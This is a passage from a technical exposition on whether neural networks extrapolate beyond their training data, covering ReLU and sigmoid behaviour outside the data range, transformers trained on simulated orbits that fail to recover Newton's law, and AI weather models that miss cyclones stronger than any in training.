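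Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tested this objection experimentally. He trained image classifiers on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, and examined the last layer before each network's output, which had 128 units. He then trained a second network, an autoencoder, to compress those units' values into 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and reconstruct the original 128 from them. If the classifier was just as accurate with the reconstructed values, the compressed numbers must have kept the information it needed to classify the images.

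Eight numbers were enough, and sometimes four, with more accurate classifiers needing fewer. In a space with so few dimensions, nearly all the test images were inside the hull of the training images. This result doesn't contradict the measurements by Balestriero and colleagues, because most test images are outside the hull in the full 128-unit layer. The two studies reach opposite conclusions about whether networks interpolate because they measure the hull in different spaces.

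Bonnasse-Gahot then tested whether being inside the hull matters. With 16 numbers in the bottleneck, only about half of the test images were inside, so he could compare them with the images outside. An image's distance from its nearest training example predicted correct classification much better than whether the image was inside the hull. Images close to a training example were likely to be classified correctly even if they were outside the hull, and accuracy was lower for distant images, including those inside it. He took this as support for Chollet's idea of local generalization.

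The classifiers do make more errors on inputs farther from their training examples, but this doesn't establish how they work. A digit that resembles no training example may be badly written, and so hard for any method to classify, including one that uses a general rule. The clock-addition network eventually got nearly all its withheld pairs right without relying on similar pairs from training. So distance can predict errors even when a network doesn't work by comparing inputs with nearby training examples.

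Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, compared predictions inside and outside the hull across 109 datasets. They used three standard classifiers, none of them a deep network, and a score with a maximum of 1. The average score was lower outside the hull, falling from 0.82 to 0.78 for the first classifier, from 0.85 to 0.76 for the second and from 0.88 to 0.82 for the third. The drop is consistent but modest. They think the hull is key to judging how well a model generalizes, but they accept that a point just outside it can be easier to classify than one in a sparse region inside.

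### Which definition the critics need

A second definition uses the data manifold, the lower-dimensional surface on which the data are thought to lie. Photographs, for example, occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and most combinations of pixels look like static. Under this definition, a network extrapolates when its input lies off the surface, as static does, but not when its input is an ordinary new photograph.

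The third definition uses the support of the training distribution, roughly the set of cases that the source of the training data could have produced. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines extrapolation as prediction outside this set. The definitions classify some ordinary cases differently. In the astronomical examples below, the inputs are a planet's distance from its star and the star's mass.

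| Case | Convex hull | Surface | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photograph from the same collection | Almost always outside | On it | Inside |
| Orbit at distance 3, after training on the Sun's planets at distances below 2 and above 5 | Inside | On its continuation | Outside |
| Neptune, after training on the Sun's planets out to Saturn | Outside | On its continuation | Outside |
| Planet of a heavier star, after training on the Sun's planets | Outside | Off it | Outside |

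The critics' claim depends on the third definition. They accept that networks do well on new cases from the training distribution, and their complaint is about cases outside it. The hull definition counts almost every new photograph as extrapolation, so it makes the claim false only by relabelling a success the critics had already conceded. It would also be a poor basis for warning users that a model is extrapolating, since the warning would almost always be on. The surface definition is closer, but it doesn't count Neptune as extrapolation, because Neptune lies on the same line of possible orbits as the other planets, only farther along.

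Another advantage of the support is that it doesn't depend on how the data is encoded. In Marcus's copying task, 3 never occurs in training, whether the numbers are written in binary or as single values. The encoding can determine whether the network copies 3 correctly, but not whether 3 is a new kind of case.

The third definition also has problems. A bell curve never reaches zero, so its support includes every number, however improbable. In practice, a network may do no better in a region that almost never appears in training than in one that never does. And nobody can list the support of a language model's training data, which may come from a large part of the internet. Still, the definition is precise enough to ask what a network does with an input outside the range of its training examples, and mathematicians can answer that for simple networks.

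### Straight lines beyond the data

The bend r(z) = max(0, z) is known as the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, so a unit in the first layer calculates r(w · x + b). Suppose an input starts at a point p and moves steadily in a direction v, so that x = p + tv, where t is the distance travelled. The sum inside the bend is then

(w · p + b) + t(w · v),

which changes at a constant rate as t increases. It can therefore cross zero only once at most. Before and after that crossing, the unit's output is a straight line, so the unit contributes at most one kink along the whole path.

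Once the input has passed the first layer's last kink, each first-layer unit either stays at zero or changes at a constant rate. The sums entering the second layer then also change at constant rates, so each second-layer unit has at most one more kink, and the same holds for every later layer. Because the network has a finite number of units, it has a last kink, and beyond that its prediction is a straight line, whatever it was trained on.

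A network with two units shows what this means. Suppose it has to match y = x² at x = 0, 0.5 and 1, where the correct values are 0, 0.25 and 1. The function

f(x) = 0.5 · r(x) + r(x − 0.5)

does so exactly. Its slope is 0.5 between the first two points and 1.5 between the last two. In between, its error is never more than 0.0625. But there are no kinks after 0.5, so the slope stays at 1.5 for ever. At x = 3 the network predicts 4, whereas the true value is 9. At x = 10 it predicts 14.5, and the true value is 100.

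More data from the same range would barely help. With eleven evenly spaced examples between 0 and 1 and a kink at each one except the last, the final slope is 1.9, and the predictions are 4.8 and 18.1. Even with unlimited examples, the final slope would rise only to 2, the slope of x² at x = 1, and the predictions to 5 and 19. The network would then be practically perfect on any held-out test between 0 and 1.

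This example puts all the kinks inside the training range. A large network could in principle have kinks far outside it and follow some complicated path before settling down, so the fact that it ends in a straight line doesn't say what happens just past the data. Xu and colleagues addressed this with a theorem about how quickly the straight line appears. Along any direction v from the origin, their result is that

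[f((t + h)v) − f(tv)] / h → βᵥ as t → ∞,

for any step h > 0. The left side is the average slope over the step, and βᵥ is a constant that depends on the direction and the training data. The difference between the two shrinks at least in proportion to 1/t.

The theorem covers only ReLU networks with a single inner layer, trained to reduce the squared error, in an idealized limit called the neural tangent kernel regime. In this limit the network is infinitely wide, its random starting weights have a particular scale, and training moves in infinitely small steps. No real network meets all these conditions, but Xu and colleagues also trained ordinary networks of various widths and depths. They found that a straight line accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in these networks' predictions along directions leading out of the training range. The predictions became linear almost immediately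 outside that range, so the networks extrapolated badly on squares, cosines and square roots.

### Networks that flatten out

Before ReLU became standard, most networks used smooth S-shaped activation functions. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(z), rises from −1 to 1, and the sigmoid from 0 to 1. Both level off quickly at either end. For example, tanh(1) is 0.76, tanh(3) is 0.995, and tanh(10) differs from 1 by only a few billionths.

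As an input moves away from the data, the sum inside each first-layer unit grows without bound, unless the sum doesn't depend on that direction. Each unit's output therefore settles at one of its two limits. The second layer's inputs then hardly change, so its outputs and those of later layers hardly change either, and the network's prediction flattens to a constant. For x², this is worse than a straight line, because the prediction eventually stops rising.

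Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, a workshop paper, prove this for networks with one input and one output. To the right of a training range that ends at b, there are constants C and κ, which depend on the weights, such that

|f(x) − f_∞| ≤ C · e^(−κ(x − b)) as x → ∞,

where f_∞ is the value at which the network levels off. In the main text, however, they describe the network as converging to a constant "as it approaches the border of the training domain". Their proof doesn't show that. It shows flattening far beyond the border, and how far depends on κ, which can be very small. The function tanh(x/100), with training data between −1 and 1, is almost perfectly straight at the border. It reaches 0.76 only at x = 100 and 0.995 at x = 300. A network that did flatten at the border could not fit data that were still rising there.

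They also tried a remedy. They argue that a network extrapolates poorly because it is built from many copies of the same kind of part, whereas the formulas of physics combine different kinds. Their modified network adds the outputs of several smaller networks of different depths, all with sigmoid units. They compared its average squared error outside the training range with that of a standard network on four functions.

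| Function | Standard network | Modified network |
|---|---|---|
| Sine | 1.172 | 0.082 |
| Complex periodic function | 1.592 | 0.416 |
| Quadratic | 0.218 | 0.149 |
| tanh | 0.0018 | 0.0076 |

The change cut the error on the sine by a factor of 14, but the standard network had done poorly there. Its average squared error was 1.172, while always answering 0 would give at most 1, because a sine stays between −1 and 1. The change reduced the error on the quadratic modestly and made the error on tanh about four times larger.

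The last result makes sense because a sigmoid is a shifted and rescaled tanh, and a standard sigmoid network already levels off as tanh does. The modification gave the network more freedom to depart from that shape, which helped with waves and hurt with tanh.

The flattening theorem also applies to the modified network. Each of the smaller networks eventually levels off, so their sum does too, and no such network can follow a sine wave for ever. The results on electricity data may reflect this, since the modified network's error was 23 per cent lower for the shortest forecasting window but only 1 per cent lower for the longest. The experiments were small, and the electricity figures are averages of just three runs. The experiments provide some evidence that a different architecture can extend a network's useful range, but only weak evidence for the general theory about varied parts.

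### Building in the right operation

A network that continues in straight lines extrapolates perfectly if the truth is a straight line. For a ReLU network, then, it can help to rewrite a problem so that what is left to learn is linear. Kepler's law shows how much difference this can make. If a network takes distance as its input and predicts the period, and simply continues the line from Jupiter through Saturn, it gives Neptune a period of about 110 years instead of 165. But taking logarithms of both sides of T² = a³ gives

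ln T = 1.5 · ln a,

which is a straight line. A network that takes ln a as its input and predicts ln T only has to keep going. For Neptune, ln 30.07 is 3.40, and 1.5 times that is 5.11, which corresponds to a period of 165 years. The data are the same, and so is the type of network. The only difference is that somebody knew to use logarithms.

Even when the rule is linear, the training data have to cover the right directions for a network to extrapolate correctly. The functions x and r(x) agree for every positive number, but at x = −5 the first gives −5 and the second gives 0. If all the training examples are positive, they can't determine which function a ReLU network should learn. Xu and colleagues proved that, in the same idealized setting as before, a ReLU network with enough data will learn a linear rule correctly everywhere if there are training examples in every direction from the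 origin. In their experiments, the errors were much larger when some inputs were always negative or one never varied.

The heavier star fails this condition. With the star's mass included, the law in logarithms is

ln T = 1.5 · ln a − 0.5 · ln M,

which is still linear. For the Sun's planets, ln a takes both signs, since Mercury and Venus are closer than the Earth and the others are farther away. But ln M is 0 in every example. No training case lies in any direction where the mass changes, and the weights attached to ln M never receive a correction, just like the weight on the last digit in Marcus's copying task. Logarithms make Neptune easy, and do nothing for the heavier star unless the training data include some other mass.

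Xu and colleagues point out that false cues cause similar trouble. If camels appear only in deserts in the training photographs, the combination of a camel and any other background is missing, and the network may get photographs with that combination wrong.

Designers can also build an operation into the network itself. Consider finding the shortest route from one town to all the others. A standard method repeatedly updates the best known distance D to each town u by checking its neighbours v:

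D(u) = the minimum over v of [D(v) + length of the road from v to u].

Suppose one neighbour of u is 3 kilometres from the start and has a 4-kilometre road to u, while another is 8 kilometres from the start and has a 1-kilometre road to u. The routes through them are 7 and 9 kilometres long, so D(u) is 7. Taking the minimum is nonlinear, but the addition inside the brackets is linear. A graph network with the minimum built in only needs to learn the addition, which it can extend to roads much longer than any in training. The more usual design adds up the messages from the neighbours, so the network has to approximate the minimum with its own nonlinearities, and the approximation breaks down outside the training range. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the networks with a built-in minimum extrapolated much better.

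They did something similar for bodies moving under gravity. A graph network that received each body's mass, position and velocity extrapolated poorly to new masses and distances. It did better when the researchers also gave it, for each pair of bodies, the quantity

m · (difference in position) / (distance)³.

Apart from a constant, that is Newton's law for the pull of one body on another, so the researchers had supplied the hard part and left the network to do the adding. (A weaker kind of built-in structure produced a force law in the work by Cranmer and colleagues.)

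The built-in operation has to match the problem quite closely. Networks with a squaring operation in place of the ReLU extrapolated quadratic functions well with two layers but not with four, because repeated squaring produces fourth and higher powers. Xu and colleagues also found that the right operation mattered much less within the training range than outside it. A developer who compares designs on an ordinary test set may therefore be unable to tell which one will extrapolate.

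This applies most directly to networks whose inputs are quantities that can grow without limit. A language model's inputs are fragments of text from a fixed list, so an individual fragment can't grow in this way. The model's unfamiliar cases are mostly new combinations of fragments or longer sequences of them, and the theorems about straight lines and constants are little help in predicting how it will handle them.

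### No extrapolation without assumptions

The three examples at x = 0, 0.5 and 1 fit x², but they fit this function just as well:

g(x) = x² − x(x − 0.5)(x − 1)/3.

The extra term is zero at all three points. At x = 3 it subtracts 5, so g(3) = 4, which is what the two-unit ReLU network predicted. If the data had come from g, the network's prediction would have been right and 9 would have been wrong. More examples between 0 and 1 would rule out this g, but no number of them could rule out a function that equals x² up to 1 and does something else afterwards.

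For any learner, human or machine, the data leave infinitely many possible continuations, which is why Dakhmouche and Gorji call extrapolation "ill-posed". Interpolation also needs assumptions, because a function could vary wildly between two examples. More examples from the training distribution would expose a bad assumption about the gaps between examples, but not one about cases the distribution never produces.

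Researchers can at least state their assumptions. Dakhmouche and Gorji prefer functions that obey simpler differential equations, a version of the usual preference for simplicity. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* assumes that data will vary in use much as it varies between the sources of training data, though the differences may be larger. Its method therefore penalizes a network for being more accurate on one source than on another. In one experiment, the colour of a handwritten digit predicted its label better than its shape did, but colour was more reliable in some sources than in others. The penalty pushed the network towards using shape, which still predicted the label when the researchers reversed the link between colour and label.

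Orbits show the appeal and the limits of this assumption. If the training data included both the Sun's planets and Jupiter's moons, a version of Kepler's formula that omits the central body's mass would give the moons periods about 32 times too short, and the penalty on it would be large. If the data included only the Sun's planets, there would be no second system to compare them with, and the formula would pass.

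When we extrapolate with Kepler's law, we assume that the same power of distance applies farther out and that nothing else matters. With a ReLU network, we assume that the slope at the edge of the training data continues, and with a sigmoid network, we assume that the quantity being predicted eventually levels off. Each assumption holds for some systems and not for others. To judge whether a network will extrapolate correctly, we therefore need to know which assumptions come from its design and training, and whether the system it predicts satisfies them.

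## Whether predicting orbits yields the law of gravity

Planetary orbits are a good test of which assumptions a network has learned, because physicists know the correct law and can simulate as many orbits as they like. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict simulated orbits, then tested whether it had learned Newton's law or only how to predict positions.

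The training data consisted of 20 billion tokens (the units of a transformer's input) from 10 million simulated solar systems. Each system had up to ten planets, at average distances of 0.3 to 42 astronomical units from a star with 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's mass. The star's mass therefore varied in training, unlike in the example of the network trained only on the Sun's planets. The network received the bodies' positions at regular intervals, but no masses, speeds or forces, and had to predict their next positions.

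The model's forecasts for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means that the predictions account for all the variation in the true values. Even a hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousand times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

Predicting these orbits does not require the concept of force. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every planet followed an exact ellipse. A forecaster could get a perfect score with Kepler's laws alone, by fitting an ellipse to the first part of an orbit, noting how fast the planet moves along it and continuing the curve.

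### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues wanted a test that the network could not pass just by forecasting well, so they looked at how it learns something new. A physicist who sees a few values of an unfamiliar quantity measured on planets will guess that it depends on their positions, velocities and masses. If the network has learned to describe a planetary system in the same terms, its inductive bias should lead it to similar guesses.

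The procedure is easiest to follow in a simpler case that they also studied. A walker starts at the first of five positions in a row and at each step moves left, moves right or stays put. The moves "right, left, right" and "right, stay" both end at position 2, while "right, right" ends at position 3. A network first learns to predict the next move in long lists of this kind. The researchers then

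1. invent a task by flipping a coin for each position, so that every list ending there gets the same label, 0 or 1;
2. fine-tune the network on 100 labelled lists, which means continuing its training on this small new dataset;
3. record its answers for other lists;
4. repeat all this for 100 invented tasks, starting from the original network each time.

Two scores summarize the answers. Write m_D(x) for the answer that the network gives to input x after fine-tuning on dataset D, and φ(x) for the true state, here the walker's position. Then

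R-IB = P[ m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given φ(x) = φ(x′) ],

D-IB = 1 − P[ m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ].

R-IB, the bias towards respecting state, measures how often two inputs in the same state get the same answer. D-IB, the bias towards distinguishing state, measures how often two inputs in different states get different answers. Both are necessary, because a network that always answers 1 has a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of zero. Different states share a label half the time by chance, so even a perfect learner would have a raw D-IB of one half. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

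Orbits don't have a short list of possible states, so the researchers used a continuous version of the probe. Each invented quantity was a weighted sum of the numbers describing a planet's state (its position and velocity relative to the star, and the two masses). They compared the fine-tuned network with a simple learner that received those numbers directly. If the network had the right bias, its answers for two orbits would be close whenever the simple learner's were. The match was poor, and the network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

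### Asking for the force

In a more direct test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to output the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ the star's and r the distance between them. For our solar system, they gave the network the true force at 1 per cent of the points and had it predict the rest. They scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1. Most of the Sun's planets have nearly circular orbits, so for them the correct answer was always close to an arrow of length 1 pointing at the Sun, but the network's predictions were still poor.

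The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 systems, and used symbolic regression to find a formula that fit its predictions. They did this for five samples of systems and got a different formula each time, none of which resembled Newton's law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). No simulated planet had more than a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so 2.19m₁ is always close to zero, and this formula gives practically the same force for every planet at every distance.

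For comparison, the researchers gave the true masses and distances to a simple learner that finds the two most similar examples and averages their forces. Symbolic regression on its predictions found Newton's law in all five samples. This shows that the examples were sufficient and that the formula search worked, but not that the learner contained the law, since it only interpolates between examples. Most of the work of finding the law was choosing the right variables, which a person had already done.

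The five formulas are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the samples all came from a single fine-tuned network, which computes a single function. It is more likely that no short formula fitted that function, and that the search fitted quirks of each sample, than that the network applied five laws. The result still counts against the network having learned Newton's law, but it doesn't show what the network learned instead.

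The comparison with the simple learner was unfair in one respect, because the simple learner was given the planet's mass, m₁, while the network saw only positions. The network could hardly work out m₁ from these, since the derivation of Kepler's law from Newton's shows that a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit. The researchers did include two labelled points from every test system in the fine-tuning data, but to benefit from them, the network would have had to recognize each orbit and remember its planet's mass. The forces also varied by a factor of more than a billion across systems, and the researchers kept the version of the network with the lowest squared error, even though mistakes about weak forces hardly affect that measure.

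An additional experiment answers part of this objection. Vafa and colleagues trained another transformer on 10 million pairs of bodies with comparable masses. Both bodies in such a pair move noticeably, so their paths should reveal both masses. The resulting formula for the force, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was still wrong, although it correctly grows with mass and shrinks with distance. In the solar-system test, the scaling had removed the planet's mass from the problem, so the missing information can't explain that failure.

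### Walkers and Othello

The same probe gave mixed results for the walker and for Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested five network designs, three of which appear below. LSTMs are an older kind of recurrent network, and Mamba-2 is a newer design that also updates a memory step by step. "Untrained" networks started the invented tasks from random weights instead of weights trained on moves.

| Network | Walker: R-IB | Walker: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
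|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Mamba-2, trained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

After training on moves, every network's top prediction was always legal for the walker and legal more than 99 per cent of the time in Othello. The probe's scores were much less impressive. For the walker, they were high with two positions but fell as the number of positions rose to five. In Othello, training left the transformer's R-IB unchanged and lowered its D-IB.

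The researchers suspected that the networks group states by which moves they allow next. The walker's positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three moves, and many different Othello boards have the same legal moves. If so, a network should confuse two different states more often when their legal moves are the same. All five designs did so in both settings. For the Othello transformer, D-IB was 0.46 for boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different ones. Networks fine-tuned to output the whole board often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

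For the walker, the transformer had the lowest scores of the five trained designs, probably because it receives the entire list of moves at every step and can work out what is legal now without keeping track of anything else. The other designs have only a running memory, so they have to carry the position forward. They must distinguish positions 2 and 4, for example, because the two allow the same moves now but different moves after one step to the left.

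These results are compatible with the editing experiments by Li and colleagues, in which changing an Othello network's internal board changed its moves. A network can use a representation of the board to choose moves without using it to learn an unrelated task from 100 examples. Earlier training clearly helped with other tasks. After fine-tuning to predict which colour had more discs on the board, the transformer was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for one trained from scratch. The probe's scores for this transformer did not reflect this transfer. Across the five designs, however, better probe scores tended to go with better performance on the new tasks.

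Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training texts certainly included Newton's law. The prompt described a planet orbiting a sun and listed 450 of its positions. For ten of them it also gave the strength of the force, without labelling these numbers as forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other positions were poor. All three models are well over a year old, and the test covered only five solar systems, so it is weak evidence about current models. But it illustrates that a model can be trained on texts that state a law and still fail to apply that law to a table of numbers.

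### Whether fine-tuning destroyed the evidence

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so a network might contain something like the law and lose it during the test. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and used a linear probe to read the force from its internal activity. On 50 sets of orbits outside the training distribution, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw input and only 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network. After fine-tuning, the units that changed most carried less information about the planet's speed and distance than before, but no less about mass.

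They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. That was the case in the solar-system test, but the stars' masses varied in the larger one. They also only partly recovered the law themselves. The formula they extracted from the probe was 1/r² plus a term that depended on distance and the star's mass, whereas in Newton's law the masses multiply 1/r². The probe's estimates were off by about 25 per cent on average.

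The two groups are partly answering different questions. Internò and colleagues show that the trained network's activity contains a good deal of information about force, which the fine-tuned network's errors had hidden. This weakens any claim that the network had learned nothing about gravity. But people usually adapt a network to a new task by fine-tuning it. If a few thousand ordinary training steps erase its information about distance, the network can't reuse that information as a physicist reuses Newton's law. Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more than it did. On a supernova simulation that the networks had predicted badly, the probe found almost no trace of the energy, while full fine-tuning produced estimates with a correlation of 0.71.

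### Changing what the network receives

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the original network failed and look for the cause in how it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own list of 768 initially random numbers. At the start of training, the lists for neighbouring bins were therefore no more alike than those for bins at opposite ends of the solar system, and the network had to learn from the data which bins were close together.

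The network learned the coordinates only roughly. When Liu and colleagues read them from the trained lists with a weighted sum, R² was about 0.86. The broad layout was right, but a circular orbit turned into four fuzzy clumps. A network that lacks accurate positions can't calculate accurate distances, which it needs to calculate the force.

To see what determines the quality of the map, they trained small transformers on a simpler problem, points moving back and forth along a line. With D training tokens and V bins, they found

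1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15.

By this formula, a map with twice as many bins needs about 2.2 times as much data to be equally good. But at 7,000 bins, adding data helped less as the dataset grew, and using fewer bins helped far more. Liu and colleagues call the poor map a "deal breaker", which is probably too strong. They concede that the network could store positions in a form that a weighted sum can't read. Internò and colleagues also found that force became easier to read in deeper layers, so later layers seem to partly make up for the poor map.

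Vafa and colleagues had also tried feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins, but got worse forecasts. The problem is that each prediction becomes part of the next input, so over many steps small errors build up until the simulated planet falls into the Sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With a moderate amount of noise, ordinary coordinates gave better forecasts than bins for every dataset size they tried.

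The force appeared clearly only after a third change, to the context, which is the number of past positions the network receives. Liu and colleagues compared contexts of 2 and 100, using linear probes to look for the force and its components, and for the geometry of the ellipse, such as its length, width and orientation.

| R² of the linear probe | Context of 2 | Context of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
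| Ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the network with the short context Newtonian and the one with the long context Keplerian. Contexts in between gave intermediate results. The long context also gave more accurate forecasts. They attribute this to noise, which affects a curve fitted through many points less than a force calculated from two.

In these experiments, the network in which the force was easiest to read predicted orbits less accurately, so a developer choosing between the two by accuracy would have picked the other one. This goes further than the original finding that near-perfect prediction does not guarantee that a network has learned the law. The failure to learn the law was also not a fixed property of transformers, because a modest change to the input changed which model of the orbits the network learned.

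### How much a context of two gives away

Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew the form of Newton's mechanics, in which a body's present position and velocity determine what it does next. Two successive positions supply both. If the time between positions is a short interval Δt, the next position is approximately

rᵢ₊₁ ≈ 2rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁ − Δt² · GM · rᵢ / |rᵢ|³,

where the r's are positions measured from the Sun. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the Sun's pull.

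In the simulation, GM is 1 and Δt is 0.2. Suppose a planet on a circle of radius 1 around the Sun was at (0.980, −0.199) one step ago and is now at (1, 0). Without gravity, it would next move in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity shifts that position 0.040 towards the Sun, to (0.980, 0.199), which agrees with the planet's true position to three decimal places.

Restricting the context to two positions therefore builds in the assumption that older history doesn't matter, which is a substantial part of Newton's theory. The network still has to learn from training that the pull points at the Sun and weakens with the square of the distance. This is a weaker hint than Cranmer and colleagues gave when they built summed pairwise forces into their graph networks. But a network with only two positions can hardly make an accurate prediction without calculating something equivalent to the last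 term. Researchers studying a system whose law nobody knows would not know which context to choose, and choosing by forecasting accuracy would have led them towards 100.

### Whether the network uses the force

Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes, and a quantity that a probe can read may play no part in the prediction. The force is especially hard to interpret in this respect because in their simulation every star has the same mass, so the force depends only on the planet's current position, which the network receives as input. A probe can't get 1/r² from the raw coordinates with a weighted sum, so the network must have done some nonlinear calculation. That calculation need not have been Newton's, however. Rearranging the approximate formula gives

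force ≈ (rᵢ₊₁ − 2rᵢ + rᵢ₋₁) / Δt²,

which is just a weighted sum of three positions. If a layer of the network contains the two positions it received and the one it is about to predict, a linear probe can read off the approximate force however the network arrived at its prediction. Some of the 0.999 may therefore reflect accurate prediction and nothing more. The comparison between contexts is better evidence, because the force depends on the current position in the same way in both networks and was still easier to read in one than in the other.

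In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) trained a network to predict the motion of a pendulum, and a linear probe could read the pendulum's energy from it with an R² of 1.00. They then replaced the energy value inside the network with the value from a different swing. The resulting changes in the predicted motion had a correlation of −0.01 with the change in energy, so the network was not using the energy it appeared to represent. For a planet under inverse-square gravity, the probe's R² was 0.80 and the correlation was −0.02.

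Such a network can easily make its predictions without using energy, because the pendulum's angle and speed already determine what it does next. Force is more closely tied to the next position, so editing it would probably change the prediction. But Liao and Cao warn that such a change may not mean much. If a quantity is nearly a weighted sum of the outputs, editing it can shift the outputs for purely algebraic reasons, and the formula above suggests that force is such a quantity. (Their numbers also call for some caution, since they report one correlation as −1.02, which is impossible.) Chen, Parker and Arora (2026), in *LAWFUL*, propose checking whether a network uses a law over the whole range of conditions in which the law holds, with the Doppler law for radar as an example.

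For gravity, one such condition is the mass of the star. Suppose again that a planet was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0), but that its star is twice as heavy. The pull in one step is 0.080 instead of 0.040, so the next position is (0.940, 0.199). A network with a context of two receives the same input in both cases and must give the same answer, so it can't be right about both stars. It would need at least a third position, which would show how sharply the path had been bending. The short context therefore worked only because Liu and colleagues kept the mass fixed. With the original data, in which the star's mass varies by a factor of ten, no network limited to two positions could have predicted the orbits accurately.

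The network with the long context at least receives the information it would need to predict orbits around a heavier star, since a planet moves faster around such a star and its past positions show its speed. But training would not have taught the network to use this information, because every orbit of a given size took the same time. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that works with forces would cope better in conditions far outside its training data, but they did not test this. For a heavier star, the network they call Newtonian would fail just as Kepler's formula does.

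## Weather and molecules beyond the training record

Describing the weather takes millions of numbers, compared with a few for an orbit. Weather services use supercomputers to approximately solve the long-known equations for moving air. Machine-learning forecasts use a trained network in place of those equations, and on most days they are now more accurate than the services' traditional forecasts. The weather is therefore a good test of the critics' claim about unfamiliar cases.

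### How a learned forecaster works

The network receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and outputs the state a few hours later. For FourCastNet, one of the early models, the step is six hours:

x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t)),

where M is the network and x lists 20 quantities, such as wind and pressure, at about a million points around the globe. To forecast further ahead, the program feeds each output back in as the next input, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

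Learned weather models are usually trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made by fitting a physics-based model to observations. Their training data therefore still depend on physics, and most of these models also need a physics-based system to estimate the current state of the atmosphere before they can forecast from it.

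These networks pass a loose version of the compression test. GenCast, a forecaster from Google DeepMind, has about 57 million adjustable values, as many as there are numbers in 55 global maps of a single quantity. It learned from 40 years of such maps, so it can't have stored them.

There is now little doubt that AI weather models forecast well. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares GenCast and its successor FGN with ECMWF's ensemble, a set of 50 physics-based runs from slightly different starting states. On a standard error score for probabilistic forecasts, FGN's error for temperatures over land three days ahead was 25 per cent lower than the ensemble's, and GenCast's was 17 per cent lower. A routine statistical correction reduced the ensemble's own error by 14 per cent.

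### Forecasting cyclones stronger than any in training

A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, created some artificially by deleting from FourCastNet's training data every moment when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centre, so this removed roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. They trained new networks on the remaining data and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hPa.

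The deletion also removed a quarter of the data, so as a control the researchers trained networks on a set of the same size that kept all the strong cyclones but was missing a random selection of moments. They trained five networks on each set, from different random starting weights.

Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 kilometres per hour within a day in 2023. Nearly all the forecasts from the control networks had its pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day late. All the forecasts from the networks trained without strong cyclones had Lee weakening at first and then slowly recovering, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days. Forecasts for the other storms followed the same pattern. Even when the researchers started a forecast from a cyclone already stronger than any in training, the network predicted that it would weaken.

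The usual scores did not show this, because the networks trained without strong cyclones predicted global weather, weaker cyclones and the tracks of strong cyclones as well as the others did. They fail the test of changed conditions in much the same way as the copying network trained without odd numbers, and the control rules out a shortage of data as the cause.

The networks also had plenty of examples of pressure below 988 hPa, because winter storms outside the tropics often get that low, but these examples didn't help. A winter storm gets its energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, whereas a tropical cyclone gets it from heat released by condensing water, and wind and pressure are related differently in the two.

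For a strong tropical cyclone, physicists know that relation. Above the lowest layer of air, the pull towards the low pressure at the centre must balance the forces that push the circling air outwards:

g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV.

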